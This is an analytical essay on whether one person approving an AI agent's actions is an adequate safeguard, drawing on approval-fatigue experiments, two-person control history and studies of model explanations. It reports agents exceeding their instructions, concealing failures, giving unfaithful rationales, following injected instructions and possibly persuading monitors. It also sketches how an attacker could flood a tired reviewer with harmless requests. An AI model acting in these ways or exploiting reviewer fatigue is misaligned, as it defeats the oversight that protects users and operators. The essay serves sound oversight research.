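# Should one person be able to approve an AI agent's consequential actions?

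## What happens when a person approves an AI agent's action?

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through software tools. It can run commands, edit files, send messages or make payments, usually in a long series of steps towards a task that a person has set. Many of these steps are harmless and easy to undo. Others are consequential, meaning that they are hard to reverse or that they affect people, money, data or systems beyond the agent's own workspace. Much agent software therefore has an approval step for consequential actions. The agent stops and shows a person a request, and the action runs only if the person agrees.

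Having a person approve an AI agent's actions is usually called keeping a "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the idea to several older traditions, including aviation, where an operator watches an automated system for trouble, and autonomous weapons, where a person must authorize the use of force. The person approving an AI agent's action is usually alone and often has little information beyond the agent's own explanation of why the action is right. Whether one such person is a sufficient safeguard depends a good deal on what happens between the agent's proposal and the action.

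### One request from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, an engineer asks an agent to free some space on a company's storage server. The agent looks for the largest folders and finds one full of database backups, which the company would use to restore its customer records after a fault. It decides to delete the backups more than 90 days old.

A language model only produces text, so it cannot delete anything itself. Instead, it writes a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool and gives the input for it. Here the tool is the command line, and the input is something like `find /backups/db -name '*.dump' -mtime +90 -delete`, which deletes backup files in the folder that were last changed more than 90 days ago. A separate program around the model receives the call and determines what happens to it. In the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic stresses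 that this program, not the model, enforces the permission rules. Instructions to the model affect what it tries to do, but they don't change what the program allows.

Before running the call, Claude Code checks it against the rules that deny, then those that ask, then those that allow, and applies the first match. Commands that only read, such as a folder listing or a plain `find`, run without a prompt, so the engineer may not have approved anything up to this point. Once `-delete` is added, `find` no longer counts as read-only, and Claude Code shows an approval prompt if it is in the mode where a person reviews actions by hand.

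The approval prompt is short. The example in Anthropic's documentation has a title, a one-line description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command, and a question asking whether to proceed, with a few versions of yes and no underneath. For the backups, the description might read "Delete old database backups". The model writes that description, so even a short prompt contains some of the model's rationale, meaning whatever the model writes in support of its proposed action. More of the rationale often appears further up the screen, such as a sentence saying that newer backups have replaced these files and that removing them is safe.

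Execution pauses until the person responds, and in Anthropic's developer toolkit it can wait indefinitely. The person may approve the tool call as it is, change the input and then approve it, or refuse and give a reason. The model receives that reason and may try another approach.

An approval may cover only one call, in which case the tool runs with the input shown on the screen. For many commands in Claude Code, the person can instead choose "yes, and don't ask again". Claude Code then saves a rule that lets matching commands in that project run without a prompt. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that such standing permissions move human judgment from the moment of the action to the moment of the grant. It advises developers to rule them out for high-risk operations or to ask for fresh confirmation at intervals.

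Even when a person approves a single call, they may not know everything it will do. The engineer approves the text of a command, but which files it matches is determined only when it runs. Suppose the nightly backup job broke four months ago and nobody noticed. Every backup in the folder is then more than 90 days old, so the command deletes them all. The prompt showed the command accurately, but it didn't show that the server had stopped making new backups.

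### Three roles, usually one person

The engineer in this story has three roles. The requester gives the agent the task, the reader studies the model's rationale and may question the model about it, and the approver decides whether the action runs. Most agent tools are designed on the assumption that one person fills all three. In OpenAI's developer documentation, the model decides whether an action is needed, and the run then pauses for a yes or no from a person identified only as "you". *Human in the Loop*, a page from the Strands Agents toolkit, has an example in which a request to delete temporary files brings up a prompt at the same terminal, where the user must type "confirm" in full.

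AWS distinguishes tools in which the end user approves the agent's action from workflows that send the request to a separate reviewer. These workflows record who answered and when, and normally block the action if nobody answers in time.

Combining the roles of requester, reader and approver has an advantage, because whoever set the task knows best what "free some space" was supposed to mean. But the roles also conflict. The requester wants the work finished, and the reader may have spent an hour absorbed in the agent's description of the problem, while the approver ought to be asking what could go wrong. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who must pursue their own goal while checking the agent's accuracy, judging the safety of each step and foreseeing its consequences. They doubt that current interfaces help users do all this at once.

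### Two ways to be wrong

An approver can err by approving a harmful action or by refusing a harmless one. The unsafe approval rate is the share of harmful proposals approved, and the wrongful refusal rate is the share of harmless proposals refused. Either rate is easy to bring to zero on its own, since an approver can simply refuse everything or approve everything.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates that show this trade-off for an automated check, in which a second model allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person. A quick filter instructed to err towards blocking let through 6.6% of real actions in which an agent had overstepped, and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding a slower second stage to re-examine whatever the filter had flagged cut the share of ordinary actions blocked to 0.4%, but raised the share of overstepping actions let through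 to 17%.

Which version is better? That depends on how common harm is and what each error costs. If *p* is the share of proposals that are harmful, *u* the unsafe approval rate, *w* the wrongful refusal rate, *L* the loss from a harmful action and *c* the cost of a needless refusal, then the expected cost per proposal is

*p · u · L + (1 − p) · w · c*

Suppose one proposal in a thousand is harmful. Over 10,000 proposals, the quick filter would let through about 0.7 harmful actions and block about 850 harmless ones, while the two-stage version would let through 1.7 and block 40. The quick filter is the better choice only if one harmful action does more damage than roughly 780 needless refusals. That number is rough because the rates for overstepping actions come from only 52 cases. If a needless refusal wastes two minutes, 780 of them waste 26 hours of work. The same error rates can therefore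 be acceptable for one kind of action and reckless for another, since losing a company's only backups could easily do more damage than 26 hours of wasted work, while losing some scratch files would not.

Wrongful refusals and needless interruptions also reduce safety, an effect the formula leaves out. A very cautious design can prompt people so often that they tire of it and switch the prompts off, which leaves no check at all. Claude Code has a setting for this, with the word "dangerously" in its name. Anthropic lists it as one of two ways users escape approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering many prompts.

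### Why a proposal may be bad

Anthropic sorts the reasons for dangerous agent actions into four, and the backup command could come from any of them.

The agent may exceed its instructions, as when the engineer meant temporary files and the agent chose the backups because they were the largest item on the disk. Anthropic's log of internal incidents includes a similar case. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of code). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Such cases are hard to catch because the agent's reasoning looks like ordinary problem-solving.

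The agent may also make an honest mistake about how far the effects of its action reach, as with the broken backup job. Or it may follow instructions that an outsider has planted in something it read, an attack known as prompt injection. An intruder who plans to demand a ransom would want the backups deleted first, and could leave a note in the folder telling any agent that reads it to delete them.

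Finally, the agent may pursue an aim of its own, for instance by deleting a backup that would expose an earlier failure. In the period of its Claude 4.6 models, Anthropic wrote that it tests for this but was not seeing it in practice. That doesn't establish whether later models do it.

In all of these cases the engineer sees the same command, which doesn't reveal what caused the agent to propose it. The agent's rationale is a more reliable guide in some cases than in others. If the agent has overstepped, it may describe accurately what it is doing, and a careful reader can then catch the problem. If it has misjudged the facts, its rationale will repeat the error. If it is following planted instructions or pursuing a hidden aim, the rationale may be part of the deception. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave reasoning that did not reflect what drove their actions, or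 wrote reports that concealed failures.

### Why an approver may let it through

The most obvious failing is inattention. A person who sees the fortieth prompt of the day may approve it without reading it. Experiments can measure how often this happens. A person may also lack the knowledge to judge the action, and more care doesn't fix that. An engineer who has never worked with the backup system can study the command for ten minutes and still not think to ask when the last backup ran.

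An approver who pays attention and knows the system can still be persuaded to approve an action. Mitchell and colleagues point to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and to anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Anthropic worried that an agent could persuade even its automated check, so it removes the agent's prose before the checking model sees the case. Otherwise, the agent could supply lines such as "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier".

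Approval can also fail because the approver is under pressure or acting in bad faith. The pressure is usually mundane, such as a full disk and a waiting manager, but bank robberies provide more extreme examples. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, recounts the 2004 robbery of the Northern Bank in Belfast. The robbers seized relatives of two bank officials who held keys to the vault, and the two men let them in. In the 1983 Brink's-Mat robbery near Heathrow, an employee working with the robbers told them which two guards each knew part of the vault combination. These cases show that adding a second key holder protects against one person's lapse, but much less against someone who can put pressure on both.

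### Where shared authorization comes from

Pedersen found that finance used two-key controls about a century before missile crews, the example many people know. In 1855 a railway company carried gold from London towards Paris in safes with two locks, each with a different key. Thieves stole gold from the safes anyway, using wax impressions of both keys and help from inside the company. In 1904 a committee of the American Bankers' Association advised safe-deposit companies to have two people present whenever they opened or closed their vaults, largely to protect the companies against claims from customers. By 1914 one such company had told a court that its boxes opened only with the renter's key and the company's key together.

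Banking supervisors have since defined these practices precisely. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's *Internal Routine and Controls* (2004), a chapter of the US regulator's manual for bank examiners, distinguishes three. Segregation of duties, known as separation of duties in computer security, means arranging work so that "no one person dominates any transaction from inception to termination". Joint custody makes two or more people equally accountable for an item, as with two keys to a vault. Dual control means that one person verifies or approves another's work.

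The regulator's reason for dual control is that one party's work serves as proof that the other's is accurate. An approval prompt resembles dual control because the agent does the work and a person approves it, but an engineer who relies on the agent's own description of the backups doesn't provide that proof.

The earliest nuclear document that Pedersen found is a presidential memorandum of June 1962 on locks for nuclear weapons. One aim listed in its attachment is protection against "actions by an individual psychotic". The two-person rule of later decades also covers error. The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) set up "no-lone zones", where at least two authorized people had to be present during any task. Each had to know the task's safety requirements and be able to detect an incorrect act promptly. Two people with only interim certification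 could not form a team. *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) has since replaced the 2013 instruction.

Computer security adopted the principle in the 1970s. When a lock needs two keys and different people hold them, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Pedersen recounts that in 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to split a secret into *n* shares so that any *k* of them recover it and *k* − 1 reveal nothing. Later software enforced separation of duties by dividing a task among roles that one user cannot hold at the same time.

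### Four ways to limit the lone approver

Four designs apply this experience to AI agents. The first withholds the model's rationale, so the approver sees only the command and facts from elsewhere, such as the date of the last successful backup. The second lets one person question the agent at length while another, who has not read its case, decides. The third is a quorum, or *k*-of-*n* rule, under which the deletion runs only if at least *k* of *n* named approvers agree, say two out of three. The fourth is a veto window, a fixed delay between approval and execution, perhaps a day, in which someone can still cancel the deletion.

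## How often does a lone reviewer approve a harmful action?

Anthropic showed people one plainly dangerous command among the routine ones they were approving, and about six in seven approved it. The company reported the experiment in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), its announcement that an automated check would take over most approval decisions in its coding agent.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and answered an AI agent's approval prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command could not run because only the displayed text had changed.

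The testers refused the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Their unsafe approval rate was about 86%, with a margin of error from chance of about two points either way. Auto mode, the automated check, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only 6 of the commands it allowed. Adding a tester after the automated check would therefore have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943, and neither would have stopped the other 110.

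The catch rate also fell as sessions went on, from about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue could explain this decline, but Anthropic did not report how it chose when to make the swap, so part of the drop could come from differences between testers who saw many prompts and those who saw few.

The early figure is arguably more troubling, because five in six testers approved a plainly dangerous command before they had much reason to be tired. Fatigue may explain why the catch rate later fell from poor to very poor, but it can't explain the poor early rate.

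### What the approval rate in ordinary use shows

Outside the experiment, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier figure of 93%. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people approve by reflex, but the rate alone isn't enough to show this, because most prompts are harmless and careful users would approve those too.

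A reviewer who approves 97% of proposals could be catching every harmful action or almost none. Suppose again that one proposal in a thousand is harmful. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of proposals, which is more than real users do. A reviewer who refused every harmful proposal and 2.9% of the harmless ones would approve 97%. Someone who refused 3% at random would also approve 97%, including 97% of the harmful ones.

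Anthropic also compares prompts with plans, the outlines of intended work that Claude Code can present before it starts. Users reject 39% of plans, which shows that they are willing to say no. But a plan offers much more to disagree with than a single command does, and someone can reject it simply because they prefer a different approach. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers why they step in while a coding agent is working. The most common reason, which 65% gave, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% named a risky or destructive command. Users may therefore reject many plans because they are concerned about getting the right result rather than because they are looking for danger.

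The 97% also leaves out every action for which no prompt appeared. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have either used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in the bypass mode. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had allowed actions automatically, and in 31, prompts displayed a command without making clear how it would affect the files (some reports fell into both groups). Because the paper only covers cases where damage occurred, we can't use it to estimate how often review fails, but it suggests that missing review is a bigger part of the problem than bad review.

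### How far to trust Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic published these results to justify a product decision, and it chose the commands, the setting and the comparison. The counts may still be accurate, and an outside vendor recorded the answers. But Anthropic describes the commands only as clearly dangerous, so it is hard to judge how obvious the danger would have been to a typical developer. It also gives no wrongful refusal rate for the testers or auto mode in this experiment, and under the earlier formula, the catch rate alone isn't enough to tell which reviewer is better.

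The testers also had little to lose, because they were working in someone else's test environment. They may have assumed that a paid study wouldn't let them do real damage. An engineer looking after the company's only backups would probably read more carefully. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31% of respondents said they are more careful at work than on personal projects, and 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

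There is also a bias in the other direction, because real harmful actions are often less conspicuous than the ones Anthropic planted. The backup deletion, for instance, looks like ordinary maintenance. People who miss a plainly dangerous command would presumably miss more actions like it. I can't tell which bias is larger, so the 13.6% is better read as evidence that lone review can fail badly than as an estimate of how often it fails at work.

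Anthropic supports the experiment with data from real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, and cautious people may well choose manual approval for their riskiest work, which would produce a gap even if both kinds of review were equally good. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

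### What other experiments found

People did considerably better in an independent experiment with simpler prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 people who had to approve or refuse every action approved 96 of the 238 overstepping ones (40%) and 94% of the necessary ones.

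Their job was easier than that of Anthropic's testers because each prompt described the action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money, and there were only 18 prompts. Some of the overstepping was also debatable. Thirty of the 34 people approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travelers would welcome, and without that item the rate drops to 32%. Still, about a third let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, and about a third let it read their bank transactions, though neither action was part of the task.

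Yan's results also suggest that fewer prompts don't automatically make people more careful. For another 44 people, a model handled eight of the harmless actions, leaving ten prompts. They approved 46% of the overstepping actions, slightly more than the people who answered all 18 prompts. A further 35 people wrote their own standing rules in advance, mostly choosing to have the assistant ask them, and then approved 67% of the overstepping actions it asked about. Yan recruited some of this group separately, so the comparison is less secure, but choosing to be asked clearly didn't make people strict about what they approved.

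Supervision can help even when people don't understand what is wrong. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied 22 people on websites with manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked consent boxes or wording that makes an optional account look compulsory. Each person handled eight of the 16 designs alone and, for the other eight, watched a recording of OpenAI's web agent Operator doing the task. Letting the recording play counted as approval, and skipping it counted as disagreement.

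People supervising the agent avoided the trap more often than people working alone on 10 of the 16 designs, equally often on 4, and less often on 2. Tang and colleagues report an improvement on 14, which includes the ties. Supervising the agent raised avoidance from 33% to 80% on the design with pre-ticked boxes, but lowered it from 40% to 25% on the one with an account that looked compulsory. Each percentage is based on only about eleven people, so these figures are rough.

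The improvement came largely because people often stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping past the terms and conditions, whether or not they had spotted the manipulation. But they also saw less of the page. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% when working alone, and several said they had looked only at the item the agent picked. Tang and colleagues call this attentional tunneling. It is a particular worry for approval prompts, which show little except what the agent has picked.

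Detection was much worse when an outsider had manipulated the agent into acting against its user. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people each do three of nine realistic tasks with an agent that the researchers had compromised. In one task, a résumé contained a hidden instruction for the agent to favor that candidate. In another, a malicious email caused the agent to leak private information and delete the evidence. Afterwards the researchers asked whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable, and counted "unsure" as noticing.

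Among people who had seen only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% noticed a problem and 2.7% could correctly describe the attack. The share who noticed rose to 20% with a reminder next to every response and to 25% with an alert that interrupted the work. Li and colleagues give conflicting sizes for the three groups, roughly 100 each in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another, so the comparison between warnings deserves less weight than the overall finding that few people noticed. Participants also never had to approve or refuse a particular action. The 8.6% measures only whether they noticed a problem, which an approver would have to do before refusing for the right reason.

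Taken at face value, these results show that lone reviewers approved unsafe actions about 40% of the time when they read short lists of plainly worded actions, and 86% of the time when a dangerous command appeared in the middle of a coding session. The wording of the prompt may explain part of that gap. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tests this possibility in an experiment with 80 people and 960 approval decisions.

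### What developers say about their own habits

Careless approval doesn't seem to be confined to careless people, though surveys can't measure how many harmful actions people approve. In the survey by Wu and colleagues from August and September 2026, 64% of developers said they often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. The share ranged from 21% for reading secrets or other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

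Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. Wu and colleagues suggest that reviewing code and approving actions are different tasks. A developer reviewing code reads a finished text and can return to it later, while approving an action means predicting the effect of something that hasn't happened yet, often in the middle of other work.

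Of the developers who were aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't aware of any. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. Because the survey was done at one point in time, it can't show whether awareness makes people careless, but it does make a warning or a training video look like a weak remedy.

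Salerno and colleagues found similar results among software practitioners. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% that they skim them, and 21% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster.

All of this is self-reported, and people may well overstate how carefully they review. Approving without close review can also be sensible, for example when a developer has run the same harmless command a hundred times. The surveys show that the habit is common, but the harm it does depends on which actions people are asked to approve.

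### Why more review can be less safe

If attention runs down, every harmless action sent for approval uses some of the attention that a harmful one may need later. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns this idea into a simple model. The reviewer's reliability, *r(l)*, is the chance of catching a harmful action when it is number *l* in the queue:

*r(l) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, l − C))*

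*C* is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests they can handle before they start to tire. After that, reliability falls by a fixed amount, the slope, with each request until it reaches a floor, *r_min*. Turan sets the slope at 0.02 and the floor at 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every harmful action up to the 25th request, 60% of them at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th on.

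Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions in a day, and ten of them are harmful. A filter sends the riskiest-looking actions to a reviewer who can handle 25 a day, and the rest run without review. The harmful actions are spread evenly through the reviewer's queue. The table shows three filter settings, with invented figures for how many harmful actions each one flags.

| Actions sent to the reviewer | Harmful actions among them | Caught | Approved by mistake | Harmful actions never reviewed | Total harmful actions that run |
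|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 40 | 9 | 8.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 0 | 4.4 |

Sending the reviewer every request lets through almost three times as many harmful actions as sending 40. The reviewer's average reliability is 94% in the queue of 40 but 56% in the long queue, where most requests arrive after the reviewer has begun to tire.

However, asking people to review fewer actions improves safety only if the filter selects enough of the harmful ones. If it chose 40 actions at random, the reviewer would see only about four of the ten harmful actions, and about 6.2 harmful actions would run, which is worse than reviewing everything. In this example, the shorter queue does better than full review only if the filter sends the reviewer at least six of the ten.

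Turan ran the model on 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many of them chosen to be hard to judge. A language model scored their risk. At a capacity of 25, the safest setting sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let through 42% of the dangerous ones. Sending every action to the reviewer let through 57%. At a capacity of 50, the safest setting sent 72% and let through 22%, compared with 39% when every action was sent. The rates are high partly because the filter did badly on these hard cases.

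The same model shows how an attacker could exploit a tired reviewer. If the filter sends 88% of routine actions for approval, an attacker who first triggers 50 harmless actions puts 44 requests in front of the reviewer. The malicious request then arrives 45th and has a 40% chance of approval. If the filter sends only 26%, the same 50 actions produce 13 requests, and the attacker would need about 100 harmless actions before the reviewer began to tire.

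These results come from a simulation with no human reviewers. Turan assumed that reliability falls with each request instead of measuring it, as the paper acknowledges, so it is not very surprising that a long queue can do harm. Wu and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis for future work, that developers review less closely as requests pile up. Anthropic's drop from 17% to 5% is the closest thing here to a measurement of that effect.

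Anthropic's figures also suggest that the model greatly overestimates a fresh reviewer by assuming they catch every harmful action. If the reviewer instead catches 17% of harmful actions in the first 50 requests and 5% after that, reviewing all 100 actions would catch about 1.1 of the ten harmful ones, and reviewing only the 40 riskiest would catch about 1.5. The shorter queue still catches more, but more than eight harmful actions run either way. Reducing fatigue is worth doing, but it isn't enough if the reviewer misses most harmful actions from the start.

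### Does overseeing agents wear away the skill it needs?

Rest can cure fatigue, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents also gradually erodes people's skills, which rest won't restore. People gain and keep the knowledge they need to judge an action mostly by doing the work themselves, so they get less practice as they hand more of it to agents. As agents become more reliable, people also intervene less often and lose track of what is going on. The failures that remain are then the unusual ones, which demand the most skill from people who now have less of it. Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.

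Mitchell and colleagues add that the problem could reinforce itself, because developers often train and evaluate agents on signals from users, including approval. If tired or unskilled people approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favor agents that write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make careful review even harder.

Mitchell and colleagues' position paper contains no new measurements. It draws on older research into automation, studies of people using AI for other kinds of work, and developers' own accounts of losing focus. One of the more striking studies it cites found weaker brain connectivity in people who used language models to write essays, but Mitchell and colleagues call this initial evidence, and writing an essay is quite different from approving a command. The paper doesn't present a convincing test, which would follow people who approve agents'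 actions for many months and measure how many harmful ones they catch at the beginning and at the end.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on checking an agent's code, which bears on part of the argument. In it, 36 programmers used a coding agent that sometimes produced a defect that the visible tests didn't reveal. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). When they failed, they usually didn't suspect it, and in 79% of the failures they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

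More skilled programmers fixed more of the hidden defects. Beginners in the programming language fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. So if oversight erodes skill, it would probably reduce detection too. But people who often delegated work to agents did no worse than people who rarely did, whereas one would expect them to do worse if heavy use had already eroded their skill. The study tested only 36 people, on one occasion, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. Skill may also help less against deception than against honest mistakes. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, technical professionals noticed the compromised agent slightly less often than other people did, although the difference amounts to only a handful of participants.

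Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions for a person to authorize, often faster than anyone can follow. The results from Dissanayake and colleagues partly support both views. The share of hidden defects that programmers fixed rose from 28% to 51% after they had seen how their first three solutions turned out, so feedback or practice may well have helped. But their alertness after an obvious failure seemed to fade quickly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between.

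This makes one of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose worth taking seriously. They suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and giving reviewers who miss them a break or more training. Anthropic's swapped prompt was in effect one such error, and most of its testers missed it. An employer that planted errors regularly would at least know how good its approvers are.

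## Does reading the model's own arguments help or mislead the reviewer?

An approver may also let a harmful command through because they believed the agent's rationale. In the backup example, the engineer has little reason to think the deletion is safe except the agent's statement that newer backups have replaced the old ones. Whether approvers would do better without such statements depends on which of two effects is stronger.

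A model's rationale can make people accept more of its proposals, whether right or wrong. It can also help them tell the right ones from the wrong ones. To separate these effects, experiments measure how often people accept right proposals and how often they accept wrong ones. The table shows the difference with invented numbers.

| What the reviewer sees | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Gap (points) |
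|---|---|---|---|
| No rationale | 60% | 50% | 10 |
| A rationale that only persuades | 75% | 65% | 10 |
| A rationale that informs | 75% | 35% | 40 |

The accepted-when-wrong rate corresponds to the unsafe approval rate, and the accepted-when-right rate is 100% minus the wrongful refusal rate. A rationale that only persuades the reviewer raises both acceptance rates equally, while one that informs the reviewer widens the gap between them. Real rationales can both persuade and inform.

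### What explanations do to right and wrong answers

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) measured both rates in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using hard exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They recruited high school graduates who could follow the problems but would mostly struggle to solve them, much like an engineer approving a command for an unfamiliar system. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

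Each of the five groups had 25 people. One group saw only the model's answer. Each of the other four also saw either the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), a summary of that trace, an explanation arguing that the answer was right, or an explanation with arguments for and against it.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Judged correctly overall |
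|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, reading the model's reasoning trace raised people's acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and did not change their acceptance of wrong ones. People who read the trace judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same as people who read arguments on both sides, and better than the 53.8% for people who saw only the answer. Palod and colleagues go further than these data support when they call reasoning traces and one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative" on the grounds that they increase acceptance whether or not the answer is correct.

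They also write that traces and one-sided explanations increased "false trust", their term for the share of accepted answers that are wrong. But in their table, false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 40.9% to 43.9% in the other groups.

The trace seems to have helped people recognize right answers but not catch wrong ones. Seeing arguments on both sides may have helped them recognize right answers and catch wrong ones. However, each rate of accepting wrong answers comes from only about 100 judgments, so the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% could easily be chance.

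An explanation that makes people more accepting can still be worth showing. Suppose approvers behaved like these participants, and one proposal in a thousand was harmful. For every thousand proposals, a one-sided explanation would prevent about 136 needless refusals and raise the chance of approving the harmful one by 3.8 percentage points. Under the earlier cost formula, showing the explanation is worthwhile unless the harmful action does more damage than about 3,600 needless refusals, which would waste 120 hours at two minutes each. The explanation would therefore probably be worth showing for actions that affect scratch files, but not for those that affect a company's only backups.

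A larger experiment also found that explanations led people to accept correct advice more often but did not clearly affect how often they rejected wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), Mishra, Holstein and colleagues had 240 people judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. An AI model gave each person advice that was right for three cars in four, and half of the participants also saw a short explanation of it. Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People rejected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

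Overall, the explanations raised the accuracy of people's decisions by about three percentage points. Because the advice was usually right, people could gain that much just by accepting more of it. Accepting all of it would have scored 75%, higher than any group did. Evaluating approval prompts by overall accuracy can therefore mislead. When nearly every proposal is harmless, almost anything that makes approvers say yes more often will improve their accuracy, even if they also approve more of the harmful ones.

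Some participants also saw the model's separate verdicts from the car's photographs and from its technical details. They followed the advice more when they saw these verdicts agree, although Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that agreement didn't make the advice more reliable. Across all the cars, showing the separate verdicts lowered the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 41.9% to 35.8%. Reviewers may similarly be less likely to reject an agent's wrong action when it offers several reasons for it, even though all the reasons come from the same model.

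Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people factual questions that most people get wrong. An explanation raised agreement with the model's right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and with its wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. (Agreement with wrong answers started higher because the questions were chosen to be difficult, and the wrong answers often seemed more plausible.)

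In all three experiments, one-sided explanations raised acceptance of right answers more than wrong ones, so they may have been somewhat informative. But they didn't make people better at rejecting wrong answers in any of the experiments. Such explanations would help an approver avoid needless refusals, but not catch more harmful actions.

How convincing an explanation feels is also a poor guide to whether the answer is right. When participants in the study by Palod and colleagues rated a reasoning trace as helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, and only 55.8% of their judgments were correct. When they rated it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6%, and 66.7% of their judgments were correct. Most of the answers whose traces they rated unhelpful were wrong. A reviewer may therefore have good reason to refuse an action when its rationale is confusing, but a clear rationale is weak evidence that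 the action is safe.

### One model arguing one side to one judge

An experiment called consultancy comes closer to the situation of a lone approver. One model, the consultant, argues for one answer to a question, and one person, the judge, can question it before deciding. The researchers assign the consultant the right answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise, without telling the judge which. An engineer who asks an agent whether the backups are safe to delete is in a similar position, because the agent may keep defending the action it proposed.

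Researchers usually compare consultancy with debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers before the same judge. Debate is meant to spare the judge from having to find an argument's flaws alone, because pointing them out helps the opposing model's case.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested both a consultant and a debate on questions about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Judges chose between two statements before and after hearing from Claude Opus 4.5. With a consultant, the share who chose correctly fell from 51.25% to 48.75%, which is no better than chance. With a debate, it rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.

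The improvement after a debate is larger than chance would easily explain, but the advantage over consultancy is less certain. The debate group started unusually low, so it had more room to improve. The two groups' final scores are nine points apart, and judging from the percentages, the groups seem to have had only 80 and 92 people.

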